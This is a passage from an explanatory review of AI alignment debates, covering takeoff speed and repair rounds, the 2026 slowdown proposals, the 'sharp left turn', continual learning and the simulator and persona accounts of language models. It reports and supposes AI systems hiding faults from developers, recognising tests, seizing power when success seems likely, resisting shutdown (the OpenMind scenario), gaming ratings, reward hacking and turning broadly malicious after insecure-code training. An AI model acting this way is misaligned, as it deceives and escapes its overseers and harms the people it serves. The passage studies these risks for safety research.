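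Gradual progress is supposed to help by exposing faults while they do little harm. But if Amodei's dates are right and each repair takes three months, developers have two to four rounds of repairs before the same fault could be catastrophic.

Other faults may appear only when the AI has a real opportunity to do harm. Yudkowsky compares testing for them to lending someone ten dollars to learn whether you can trust them with a billion. The person might repay the ten dollars and steal the billion without any change in character, because only the billion is worth the risk. An AI that would seize power only if it expected to succeed has no reason to try while it is weak. Researchers can stage a false opportunity, but a very capable system may recognise the test. A weaker system that falls for the test may not have the faults that matter in later systems.

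At some level of ability, AI would also start to hide its faults. In 2022 Yudkowsky guessed that around half of alignment problems would first appear after AI had begun to deceive its developers. He made that guess without evidence, and the true share could be much larger or smaller. But once the deception began, a good result in a behavioural test would clearly be weaker evidence that the AI was aligned.

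Christiano responded to the 2022 list by arguing that experiments, including failed ones, can teach researchers a great deal about alignment. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and improve their methods. Carlsmith likewise thinks people might catch an AI attempting a takeover and learn from that.

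Each side sometimes attacks a more extreme position than the other holds. Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from weaker systems, and his critics can accept that there will be a first critical try. They disagree about whether the lessons will be good enough by then. Spacecraft and fortifications show that tests can miss a fatal problem, but we can't use them to estimate how often a fix that works on a weak AI will also work on a strong one.

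How far a system's ability can rise before developers need a new repair also determines how slow a takeoff would need to be. Suppose each round of repairs takes three months and developers can trust the result until ability has risen by 50%. A tenfold rise would then require six rounds, or 18 months. If each repair lasted through a threefold rise, developers would need only three rounds, or nine months. If each lasted through only a 10% rise, they would need 25 rounds, or more than six years.

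Nobody has measured this, and the right figure probably differs from fault to fault. If a fault appears only when the AI could really take over, no number of safe tests would be certain to reveal it. Extra time could still help, but researchers would have to spend it on understanding how the system works inside, so that they could predict the behaviour before seeing it.

### Less public experience and no time to stop

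Users and outside researchers also find faults that the developer missed, but only in systems they can use. In a fast takeoff, a dangerous system might exist before anyone outside the company had used anything like it. Governments would have had no incidents to respond to.

Byrnes expects an extreme version of this, in which nobody deploys brain-like AGI before it reaches superintelligence. Its developers would feel little pressure to earn money from it because it would need little compute. He also thinks their engineers would be more useful getting the next version to work than preparing the current one for customers. Superintelligence may arrive, in his view, while the developers are still testing and exploring the system internally.

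The public would have far more experience with AI at the start of a takeoff based on language models, since more than a billion people already use AI. But a company could use its newest models in its own research for months before releasing them, and in a fast takeoff the most important developments could happen during those months.

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can also pause to make repairs. If it has a three-month lead and repairs take three months, it can complete one round before the others catch up, however fast the takeoff is. In a two-year takeoff, it would have time for eight rounds without pausing, but a two-month takeoff is too short for even one, so it would have to use its lead. Pausing also gives up a larger advantage in a fast takeoff, because rivals three months behind might have systems less than a tenth as capable as the developer's.

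AI labs already have a strong incentive not to stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among the people building AI that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. This is why most proposals made in 2026 involve many companies slowing down together.

### The 2026 proposals to buy time

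In June, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026).

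The signatories cited competition as one reason, writing that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz strongly endorses the request but stresses that it was for mechanisms that could be used later. The signatories did not ask anyone to change the pace of development now.

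In September, Amodei went further and called for slowing down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If each round of repairs takes three months, that would allow four to eight more rounds.

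This is a good reason to think time is more useful now than it was three years ago. But by the same reasoning, time will be even more useful when models are closer to the dangerous level, and a fast takeoff would leave the least time at that stage.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic is starting with a voluntary wait of 14 days and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait could get longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026).

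In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison, and that the only safe course is to stop the car. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

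To show how little time this gives, Häggström supposes that the critical stretch of self-improvement takes six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, just short of one three-month repair. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, enough for four to six repairs.

Even these totals may overstate the delay, because older models and human researchers can keep improving capabilities during each wait. But Anthropic's commitment restricts only research aimed at making future models more capable. Its wording would let the company use the new model for safety research immediately, which could make each day of waiting more valuable.

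### If dangerous AI needs little compute

All these proposals assume that only a few companies can build the most capable AI, and that others can observe their work. Both assumptions are reasonable for today's largest models, because training them takes huge data centres. Byrnes agrees that delay would be valuable, but he expects existing efforts to achieve little because the brain-like AGI he envisions would need so little compute.

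Byrnes estimates that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. Knowing the location of every large data centre, and what code it was running, would help a government only slightly. Until then, researchers would do the important work by experimenting with small models and publishing the results online. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this research that discussing such regulation is a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the people trying to replace those models, who can present their own research as the safer alternative.

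A small group that made the discovery could still choose to slow down if it was far ahead and kept its algorithms secret. Byrnes thinks this could realistically stretch the takeoff by months at best. If the algorithms leaked, rivals would make the takeoff even faster, but keeping them secret would rule out public risk assessments and prevent most outside researchers from helping with alignment.

Like much of his case for a fast takeoff, his pessimism about regulation therefore depends on the estimate that human-level AI could be trained on about one gaming GPU. If it needed a large data centre, the 2026 proposals could apply to it too, provided lawmakers wrote them to cover more than language models. The proposals would still have to keep up with improvements in hardware and algorithms, which let more groups reach a given level of ability each year. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that restraint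 by the most powerful companies would only postpone the deadline unless both kinds of progress stopped worldwide.

Byrnes concludes that researchers need to work out alignment methods and safe testing procedures before the new kind of AI looks relevant. They would have no examples of it to experiment on, but he thinks they can already learn something about how it would work by studying the brain.

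## Do capabilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does?

Extra rounds of testing and repair help only if faults that developers fix in a weaker system stay fixed in a stronger one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that they won't. He expects some team to build an AI whose abilities work far outside its training. It could master physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising its most impressive feats. At the same point, its good behaviour would stop carrying over to new situations. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". It doesn't require an AI that redesigns itself, since people outdid every other animal without redesigning their brains.

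Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue goals that the operators describe in English. They also learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to give correct answers to moral questions. The company decides alignment was easy. Then one system becomes able to reason well about almost anything. It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, because avoiding that error helps it everywhere. But it no longer lets people shut it down, because being shut down would interfere with almost any goal it might have.

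Capabilities may carry over better because training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals. An AI with a false belief makes bad predictions, and its plans fail whatever it is trying to achieve, so training in many different environments pushes it towards the same accurate ways of thinking. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits every training case but goes wrong elsewhere. Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2022 list, writing that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions.

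Suppose developers train an AI to manage deliveries and reward it for high customer ratings. It might end up wanting satisfied customers or just high ratings. Either way, if it mistakes a closed road for an open one, parcels arrive late and training corrects the belief. But the two goals lead to the same behaviour until the AI finds a way to fake the ratings, so training doesn't correct the wrong goal before then. The agent that followed its partner through the coloured spheres in the wrong order is a small real example, since it kept its skills while pursuing the wrong goal.

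*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations but helps much less with acting in line with human values. On this view, the main obstacle is that the AI could understand perfectly what its supervisors want and still pursue something else, not that it would misunderstand them.

This makes the prediction hard to test on today's models. Soares doesn't count a language model's correct answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he admits that sceptics may have no reason to change their minds until it is too late. He says his own mind could be changed by a better technical understanding of intelligence, or by seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify those levels.

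*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022), by four researchers at DeepMind, divides the threat into three claims:

1. An AI's capabilities will carry over to many domains for which nobody trained it.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
3. People won't be able to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice but can't make enough progress on alignment.

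The researchers don't require that the capabilities all improve together or that they improve abruptly. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, as several of Soares's critics do. The speed of takeoff matters most for the third claim.

### The evolution analogy

Soares's main evidence for the second claim is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, a kind of success that biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Our ancestors evolved hunger and sexual desire, which helped spread their genes, but they never evolved the goal of fitness itself. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception instead of starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. Byrnes points out that if people really wanted to spread their genes, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm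 donor.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think evolution did better than this suggests. People haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may colonise the universe. The disagreement is hard to settle because evolution had no intentions. If people replaced their DNA with a molecule that made cancer impossible, nobody could say whether evolution had succeeded.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the analogy fails for a different reason. Other animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Human culture removed this bottleneck. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reached the next generation,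 culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

AI training has no such bottleneck, because it adjusts the model's weights directly. To repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process, give it billions of times more resources than the process that created it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope thinks nobody sensible would do this, so he considers evolution a poor source of lessons for AI training.

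He also denies that contraception shows a trained system behaving differently in a new environment. People alive today learned their values in the modern world, not in prehistoric Africa, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs. This is a good objection if developers train a model once and then freeze it. It is less reassuring if the AI keeps learning after deployment, because much of its training would then come from situations its developers didn't choose.

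Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AI speeds up AI research or because AI systems seek out new training data for themselves. To judge whether alignment would survive faster AI research, he lists eight alignment techniques, including RLHF, and eleven recent advances in capabilities. He doesn't expect any of the 88 pairs of a technique and an advance to conflict catastrophically, and suggests that researchers test pairs at random. He considers self-chosen data riskier, because feedback loops could carry an AI away from human values.

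The eleven advances are modest, though. They include a more efficient way to share information between chips and a better balance between model size and training data. It isn't surprising that RLHF still works after such changes, and we can infer little from this about an AI that can work out whole new fields. Pope also makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, which may differ in a new kind of network. Those are the techniques developers would need most for faults that no safe test can reveal.

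### Is it easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about?

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Beren Millidge, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion from Soares. Millidge argues that judging outcomes is easier than producing them, so an AI's sense of what is good should carry over to new situations better than its skills do. For example, reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they judge, and checking a proof is easier than finding one. An AI that is unsure whether something is good will also usually do fine if it assumes the thing is bad, whereas getting things done in an uncertain world takes exploration and risk.

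Byrnes illustrates this argument by saying that he is against making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one. If people can give an AI preferences like this at all, those preferences will cover things that nobody yet knows how to do.

Millidge's argument assumes that the AI acts on these preferences rather than merely knowing about them, and that whoever is judging can predict the outcome. It is easy to say that a plague is bad, but much harder to tell whether a forty-step plan for a new industrial process would release one.

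Soares assumes instead that training produces something more like a set of habits, which better reasoning will override. A reader who commented on Byrnes's work questioned this, arguing that evolution had to attach rewards to simple signals, such as a sweet taste, because a genome can't hold a description of anything complicated. Developers can aim at concepts a language model already has, such as honesty, and concepts carry over to new situations much better than tastes do. If training makes such a concept guide the AI's choices, the evolution analogy is much weaker. Neither side can show from good behaviour alone that training has done this.

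### When an AI makes its own discoveries

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks each side is right under its own assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. He says open-ended progress requires generating new ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them any new information.

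The mathematicians select ideas by experience and judgement, with no outside check. AI systems can already do something similar in mathematics by using proof-checking software, but no such software exists for military strategy, moral philosophy or running a business. Byrnes thinks human judgement works across all these fields and can improve without being given correct answers.

When Byrnes wrote this in January 2025, he thought no public AI model had all three ingredients to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake halfway through an answer, but its weights stayed the same, so it didn't carry the correction into the next conversation. People did most of the selection and accumulation. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures, so they can go well beyond existing human knowledge where software can check the result. This fits Byrnes's account of mathematics, but it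 doesn't show how far AI systems could get in fields where software can't check the result.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for AI training and offers a story instead. A demigod called Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She wants people to spread their genes, so she gives them a dislike of pain, a taste for sugar and an interest in exploring. She tests the design in prehistoric Africa, where it works well, and then leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

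The brain's design hasn't changed since Ev ran her tests, but people have changed their own circumstances by inventing options that didn't exist then. An AI that generates, selects and accumulates ideas would likewise give itself new options and concepts, and its developers would have tested its goals only against the old ones. Even if its intentions really were good during testing, they might not stay that way.

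Millidge's argument therefore works best when people see each new option as it arises and can say what they think of it. Soares's worry applies when the AI runs the whole process alone. Unlike Ev, who was away for 100,000 years, AI developers can stay and supervise, but a fast takeoff would make close supervision much harder. If AI systems did as much research every day as a human team does in a year, supervisors who could only just keep up with the human team would see less than 0.3% of it.

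Byrnes leans pessimistic but isn't certain. He calls an AI's chances of staying obedient through this process "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". He also mentions an option he considers a cop-out, which is to build AI with social and moral drives that people approve of and accept whatever it ends up wanting. People already do this with their children, since nobody knows what the next generation will value. But children start out with human drives, and Byrnes doesn't think current training gives AI anything equivalent by default.

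Another commenter was more optimistic because language models improve gradually and have learned about human values in great detail from court cases, philosophy and millions of personal stories. Byrnes replied that steady progress in training wouldn't rule out a large change once AI could learn by itself. But he expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

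### The sealed box

Byrnes thinks today's kind of language model would fail to make this kind of progress. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a virtual world to explore, and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity passed a similar test, making progress without anyone to give it the answers.

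The models might keep their discoveries in the context window, the text a model can take in at one time. Byrnes doubts this would work, because models struggle with large amounts of interconnected material unlike anything in their training. The alternative is to keep updating the weights, but then something has to decide which ideas are worth learning. If the models learn whatever seems right to them, errors will build up. Suppose 1% of the ideas they accept are wrong and each idea depends on the one before. A chain of 100 ideas then has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a chain of 500 has less than a 1% chance.

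Byrnes concludes that the models would have to select ideas by whether they achieve some objective. As the centuries passed, this selection would shape them more and more, and the influence of the human text they started from would fade. In his view, any good behaviour they had picked up from that text would fade with it. (Whether training towards an objective tends to produce ruthless goals is a separate question, taken up later.)

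A commenter objected that people also choose ideas by their results, yet their social instincts have survived, so a model that imitated people well enough might invent things the same way and stay kind. The commenter also wondered whether competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent a great deal by taking obsessive notes. If so, a language model with good notes might too.

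The error calculation also doesn't account for errors being corrected. People constantly accept wrong ideas and later discard them, and models in the box could test their ideas by running experiments in their virtual world. Alignment depends on whether anything similar would correct a drift in values. Someone could build in regular checks against the original values, but if the AI was also free to change them, the checks might drift too.

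### Can a model learn by imitation how to keep learning?

Byrnes replies to the commenter that language models can imitate people at one moment but not how people change. They can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But they can't reproduce the month of learning in a way that would also work for a subject missing from their training data.

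In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) uses a thought experiment to explain why a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. A reinforcement learning program starts playing the Atari game Breakout at random and improves over a million steps. A network like a language model watches and learns to predict each move, and then its developers freeze its weights. He thinks the imitator could copy moves like those it had seen, but that only the original program would keep discovering better strategies if both played another ten million moves.

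The original program improves by changing its weights. The frozen imitator would have to reproduce millions of those changes using only the temporary activity inside its network. Byrnes claims that imitation wouldn't give language models the ability to keep learning. He accepts that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could reproduce those changes, and that real networks can imitate a small number of learning steps. He also leaves open that developers might give language models the ability in some other way, such as with software that collects new examples and updates the weights.

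Several commenters thought he was underestimating what a model can do by writing. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many reasoning steps it can do before producing each token. But it can write down a conclusion, read it back and continue from there. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write explanations that are especially useful to it later.

Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which researchers train a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't build on the textbooks, however much it wrote, because it would have to make sense of the unfamiliar concepts from scratch each time it produced a token. A person would gradually understand them because her brain would change as she read. Nobody has run the experiment, so the prediction depends entirely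 on his reasoning about how these networks work.

Others argued that the limit comes from today's network designs and has little to do with imitation. One commenter trained a small network with a running memory to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training examples lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. This shows that imitation can pass on a simple learning rule, though choosing between slot machines is much simpler than inventing a science.

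Byrnes suggests a clearer test: show an imitator only the early part of another program's training and check whether it becomes better than anything it was shown. He and a commenter discussed a paper that seemed to report such a result, but the commenter eventually agreed that he had misread its graph. The imitator had learned faster than its teacher, but its training data might have included the teacher's good play from later in training.

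### What happens when language models keep learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models still lack it, but developers have built partial versions. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, updates one of its models as often as every five hours by reinforcement learning on real use. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) edits its own code in response to its test results, and raised its score on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, from 17% to 53%. These systems suggest that continual learning could arrive without a new kind of AI, but they don't refute Byrnes's claim about imitation, because they improve through updates that programmers designed.

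*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes three ways an AI's values could change after release. The simplest is that developers lose control of what it learns from. For example, an AI doing sales work might become more manipulative, as people in sales sometimes do. An AI might also reorganise its goals after thinking about them, such as by finding that honesty and helpfulness conflict and deciding that one always comes first. Finally, if many copies share a memory, a change in one could spread to the others.

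There is already some evidence of such changes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2026) found that safety training could weaken as self-improving AI agents accumulated memories of their own experience, and that agents sometimes introduced security flaws when they made and reused tools. This happened even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing a model's weights can do more damage. Jack Morris turned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b back into something like a base model just by training it on a small collection of web text.

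Other results are more encouraging. When researchers used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial behaviour only in health-related tasks, the model became less deceptive and did less reward hacking in tests unrelated to health. In a broader version, training for beneficial traits improved results on more than 80% of tests outside the training domains, compared with a model trained with the same amount of computing power. The trained models were also harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning, though the researchers couldn't yet isolate the reasons.

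This is direct evidence that good behaviour can carry over to new subjects, as Millidge would expect. But moving from health to other familiar subjects is a much smaller change than the one Soares describes, and none of these experiments measured a model's values before and after a very large gain in ability. They suggest that trained values can hold up fairly well on new tasks and still be damaged by further learning, so a lot may depend on what an AI learns from after its developers stop choosing the material.

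Developers could limit the drift. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends restricting how far an AI can move from the version its developers tested, and storing what it learns as readable text where possible. Developers could also repeat some of the AI's character training every day before putting it back to work. These measures would reduce performance somewhat if the most useful learning requires unrestricted changes to the weights.

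Testing would have to change as well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* imagines a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. It picks up hacking techniques from security researchers with legitimate questions and refuses fewer requests after users push back, so the original test results no longer describe the system people are using. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that evaluators should therefore track how a system changes after release instead of treating it as fixed. With an update every five hours, a two-month takeoff would produce nearly 300 versions to track.

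## Are language models imitators of human text?

Whether a model's good behaviour would survive much further learning depends partly on where that behaviour came from. If models behave well because they copy people who mostly behave well, the good behaviour should last as long as they still act mainly by copying. Researchers agree about the mathematics of pretraining, which determines what a perfect model would write, but disagree about how such a model would work inside and whether "copying" accurately describes what it does.

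### What pretraining rewards

The average pretraining loss (−log p for each token) over all the text is called the cross-entropy. If P is the distribution of the text and Q is the model's distribution, it splits into two parts:

−Σ P log Q = −Σ P log P + Σ P log (P/Q)

cross-entropy = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and training cannot change it. The second part is the KL divergence, which RLHF also uses to measure drift. It is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to those of the text, and the best possible model matches them exactly.

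Suppose that 70% of people who write "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% wrongly continue with "Sydney".

| Model's probability for "Canberra" | Model's probability for "Sydney" | Average loss | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.39 | 0.78 |

The model that gives the wrong answer three times in ten has the lowest loss, and the one that is almost always right has the highest. In practice, the earlier text usually contains clues about how likely the mistake is, so a good model would assign it a higher probability in a forum post than in an encyclopedia. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that matched the probabilities in human text at every position would produce whole documents, including their mistakes, as often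 as people do.

The loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so a situation that never occurs in the text adds nothing to the loss. The model's behavior in such a situation depends on how the network generalizes. The loss also depends only on the output probabilities, so two networks with very different inner workings can have the same loss.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the second point by comparing models with brains. According to a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong, but knowing this wouldn't tell us much about what a person is like.

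### Byrnes: models do what people would do

Suppose an AI writes something that forms part of a skilful plan. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes asks why it wrote that and not something else, since random output would almost never be skilful. For today's language models, his answer is "99%" that a person would have written it in similar circumstances. (The remaining 1% is post-training, a share that others dispute.)

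People imitate one another too, but only when they want to. You are more likely to try skateboarding if somebody you admire takes it up, and less likely if somebody you despise does. Training a base model involves no such choice, so the model learns to continue text as the writer did, whoever the writer was.

He thinks a model that learns human behaviour also picks up the human desires, habits and beliefs that produced it. This gives him a reason to trust a model that seems nice. People who are kind in ordinary writing are seldom plotting something, so a model that learned kindness from such writing probably isn't either.

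Byrnes expects a model in an unfamiliar situation to do roughly what a person would do, with exceptions. A lot of the training text is fiction or raw data, which doesn't show how people really behave. Networks can also generalize in ways that people don't. Some strange prompts get models to ignore their safety training, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats.

Byrnes also expects that imitation will keep language models from getting far beyond what people have already written, so he doubts that the models in his sealed box would make much progress. He still credits them with deep and wide knowledge in the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*.

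Even a perfect imitator could outperform any one person. In the Canberra example, a developer could set the model to always choose its most probable token. It would then answer correctly every time, although 30% of the people it learned from were wrong. If 70% of writers are right about each of ten questions, the model gets all ten right while a typical writer gets seven. It can also combine the knowledge of doctors, lawyers and programmers. Byrnes's ceiling therefore has to apply to ideas that nobody has had yet.

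### Yudkowsky: predicting can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that the pretraining task is harder than being the person who wrote the text. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors.

Suppose a text contains the line "8633 = 89 × 97". The author picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which is one easy step. The predictor reads from left to right, so after "8633 =" it has to factor 8633 to predict 89. Trying each prime in turn would take 24 divisions, because 89 is the 24th prime.

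A model can lower its loss by doing this extra work. Suppose each number is a single token. A model that guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes has a loss of about 3.0 on the first factor, while one that can factor gets close to zero. All of that 3.0 is divergence rather than entropy, because anyone who can factor 8633 can predict the next token with certainty. Training therefore keeps pushing the model towards learning to factor, an ability the author never needed.

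Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor very large numbers this way. But many ordinary texts are also harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing a paper only have to report how their experiment turned out, whereas a model predicting the text would have to foresee the result. A writer can spend an hour on a rap verse, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses this argument to reject the common belief that a model can't get much smarter than the smartest people who wrote its training text.

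The same argument applies to mistakes. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine an actress who knows you well enough to predict which errors you will make. She could make those errors while playing you on stage without being as error-prone as you are. Similarly, a model that writes like a friendly person of average intelligence might not be friendly or of average intelligence. On this view, we can't infer a model's motives from the characters it plays, and in an unfamiliar situation it might do something no person would. Yudkowsky would be surprised if models solved such a different problem by thinking the way people do.

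Byrnes replies that Yudkowsky is thinking of prediction as humans do it. An actress first works out what her character would say and then decides to say it, because she wants to give a good performance. In a base model, the prediction is already the output, so no desire is needed to get from one to the other.

This is a good answer about motives, but it doesn't remove the gap between what a model can work out and what it shows. A model could represent internally that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still write "Sydney" in a forum post. Hidden knowledge of this sort follows naturally from the training task, but the factoring example doesn't support the further claim that models have hidden goals.

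Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that it proves something about the task and then draws a conclusion about the network. The lowest possible loss tells us little about what a real network with limited computing power will learn. Others answered that Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. The factoring example establishes this claim, but it doesn't show how far above human level training would take a model.

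### Simulators and the characters they produce

In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed calling language models "simulators". A physics simulation applies the same rules to a rock, a storm or a person, and it doesn't share the simulated person's wishes. Janus suggested that a base model similarly applies learned rules about how text continues, and that the goals of characters in the text belong to those characters rather than to the model.

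Janus also explained why we shouldn't expect the model itself to want more predictable text. During pretraining, the model never acts on the world. Training scores each prediction against existing text, so it never rewards the model for changing what comes next.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates the idea with the game of twenty questions. The person answering thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model in that role needn't pick one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out more objects. When the guesser gives up, the model names something that fits. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well.

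They think a model treats its own character in the same way. It keeps a range of possible characters open, and the conversation narrows them down. When the Bing chatbot declared its love for one user and threatened others in February 2023, it was continuing familiar stories about rejected lovers and rogue AIs. In their view, the model is "role-play all the way down" and has no true self that a user could uncover by provoking such behaviour.

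Shanahan and his coauthors were describing base models, and noted that a model could settle on an object by recording it in hidden notes. Today's models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, so they can commit to an object or a plan more firmly than models could in 2023.

The simulator view is less reassuring than it may seem. If a character can send emails or run programs, its actions have real effects, and Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between playing an agent and being one then starts to seem unimportant. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest getting useful work from a predictive model by carefully choosing the conditions under which it makes its predictions, but they warn of potentially fatal safety problems. For example, a model asked for the best alignment paper of 2040 might reasonably predict that an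 AI wrote it, and nobody would have checked that AI's goals.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* also disputes the claim that a model trained to predict text has no influence on the world. Suppose a model finds an especially clear way to explain a formula. People learn it from their chats and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those pages. This reinforces the computations that produced the explanation. Over several generations, training could favour computations that change the world's text in ways that reinforce those same computations. This feedback loop is slow because each cycle takes a whole training run, but it gets stronger as more of the internet's text comes from AI.

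janus argued that a model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, limited by the model's own power rather than by the skill of the people who wrote its training text. But the character also has to be plausible under the model's predictions. Human text contains no examples of a scientist a hundred times better than Einstein, so it isn't clear what prompt would make a base model produce one, or whether the result would be more than a good imitation of science fiction.

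### Anthropic's account: training selects a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic extend the simulator idea to cover the training that chatbots go through after pretraining, of which there is a lot. In their basic picture, which they don't claim is original, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

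On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a model starts out 98% confident that the Assistant is an honest programmer, who leaves a security hole in one program in a thousand. It gives a 2% chance to a malicious programmer, who does so half the time. The developer then trains it on a program with a security hole:

- honest programmer: 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098
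- malicious programmer: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

The malicious programmer now has a probability of 0.01 ÷ 0.01098, or about 91%. Malicious people also do harm in other ways, so we would expect the model to start behaving badly on unrelated subjects.

Something like this happened when researchers trained models to write insecure code. The models also began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code. The calculation explains this too. If both programmers would write insecure code on request, the example gives no reason to suspect malice, so the 2% doesn't change.

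Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to treat all fine-tuning as this kind of updating. They are also unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything a chatbot does, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. This is close to Yudkowsky's actress, though the actress is human. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

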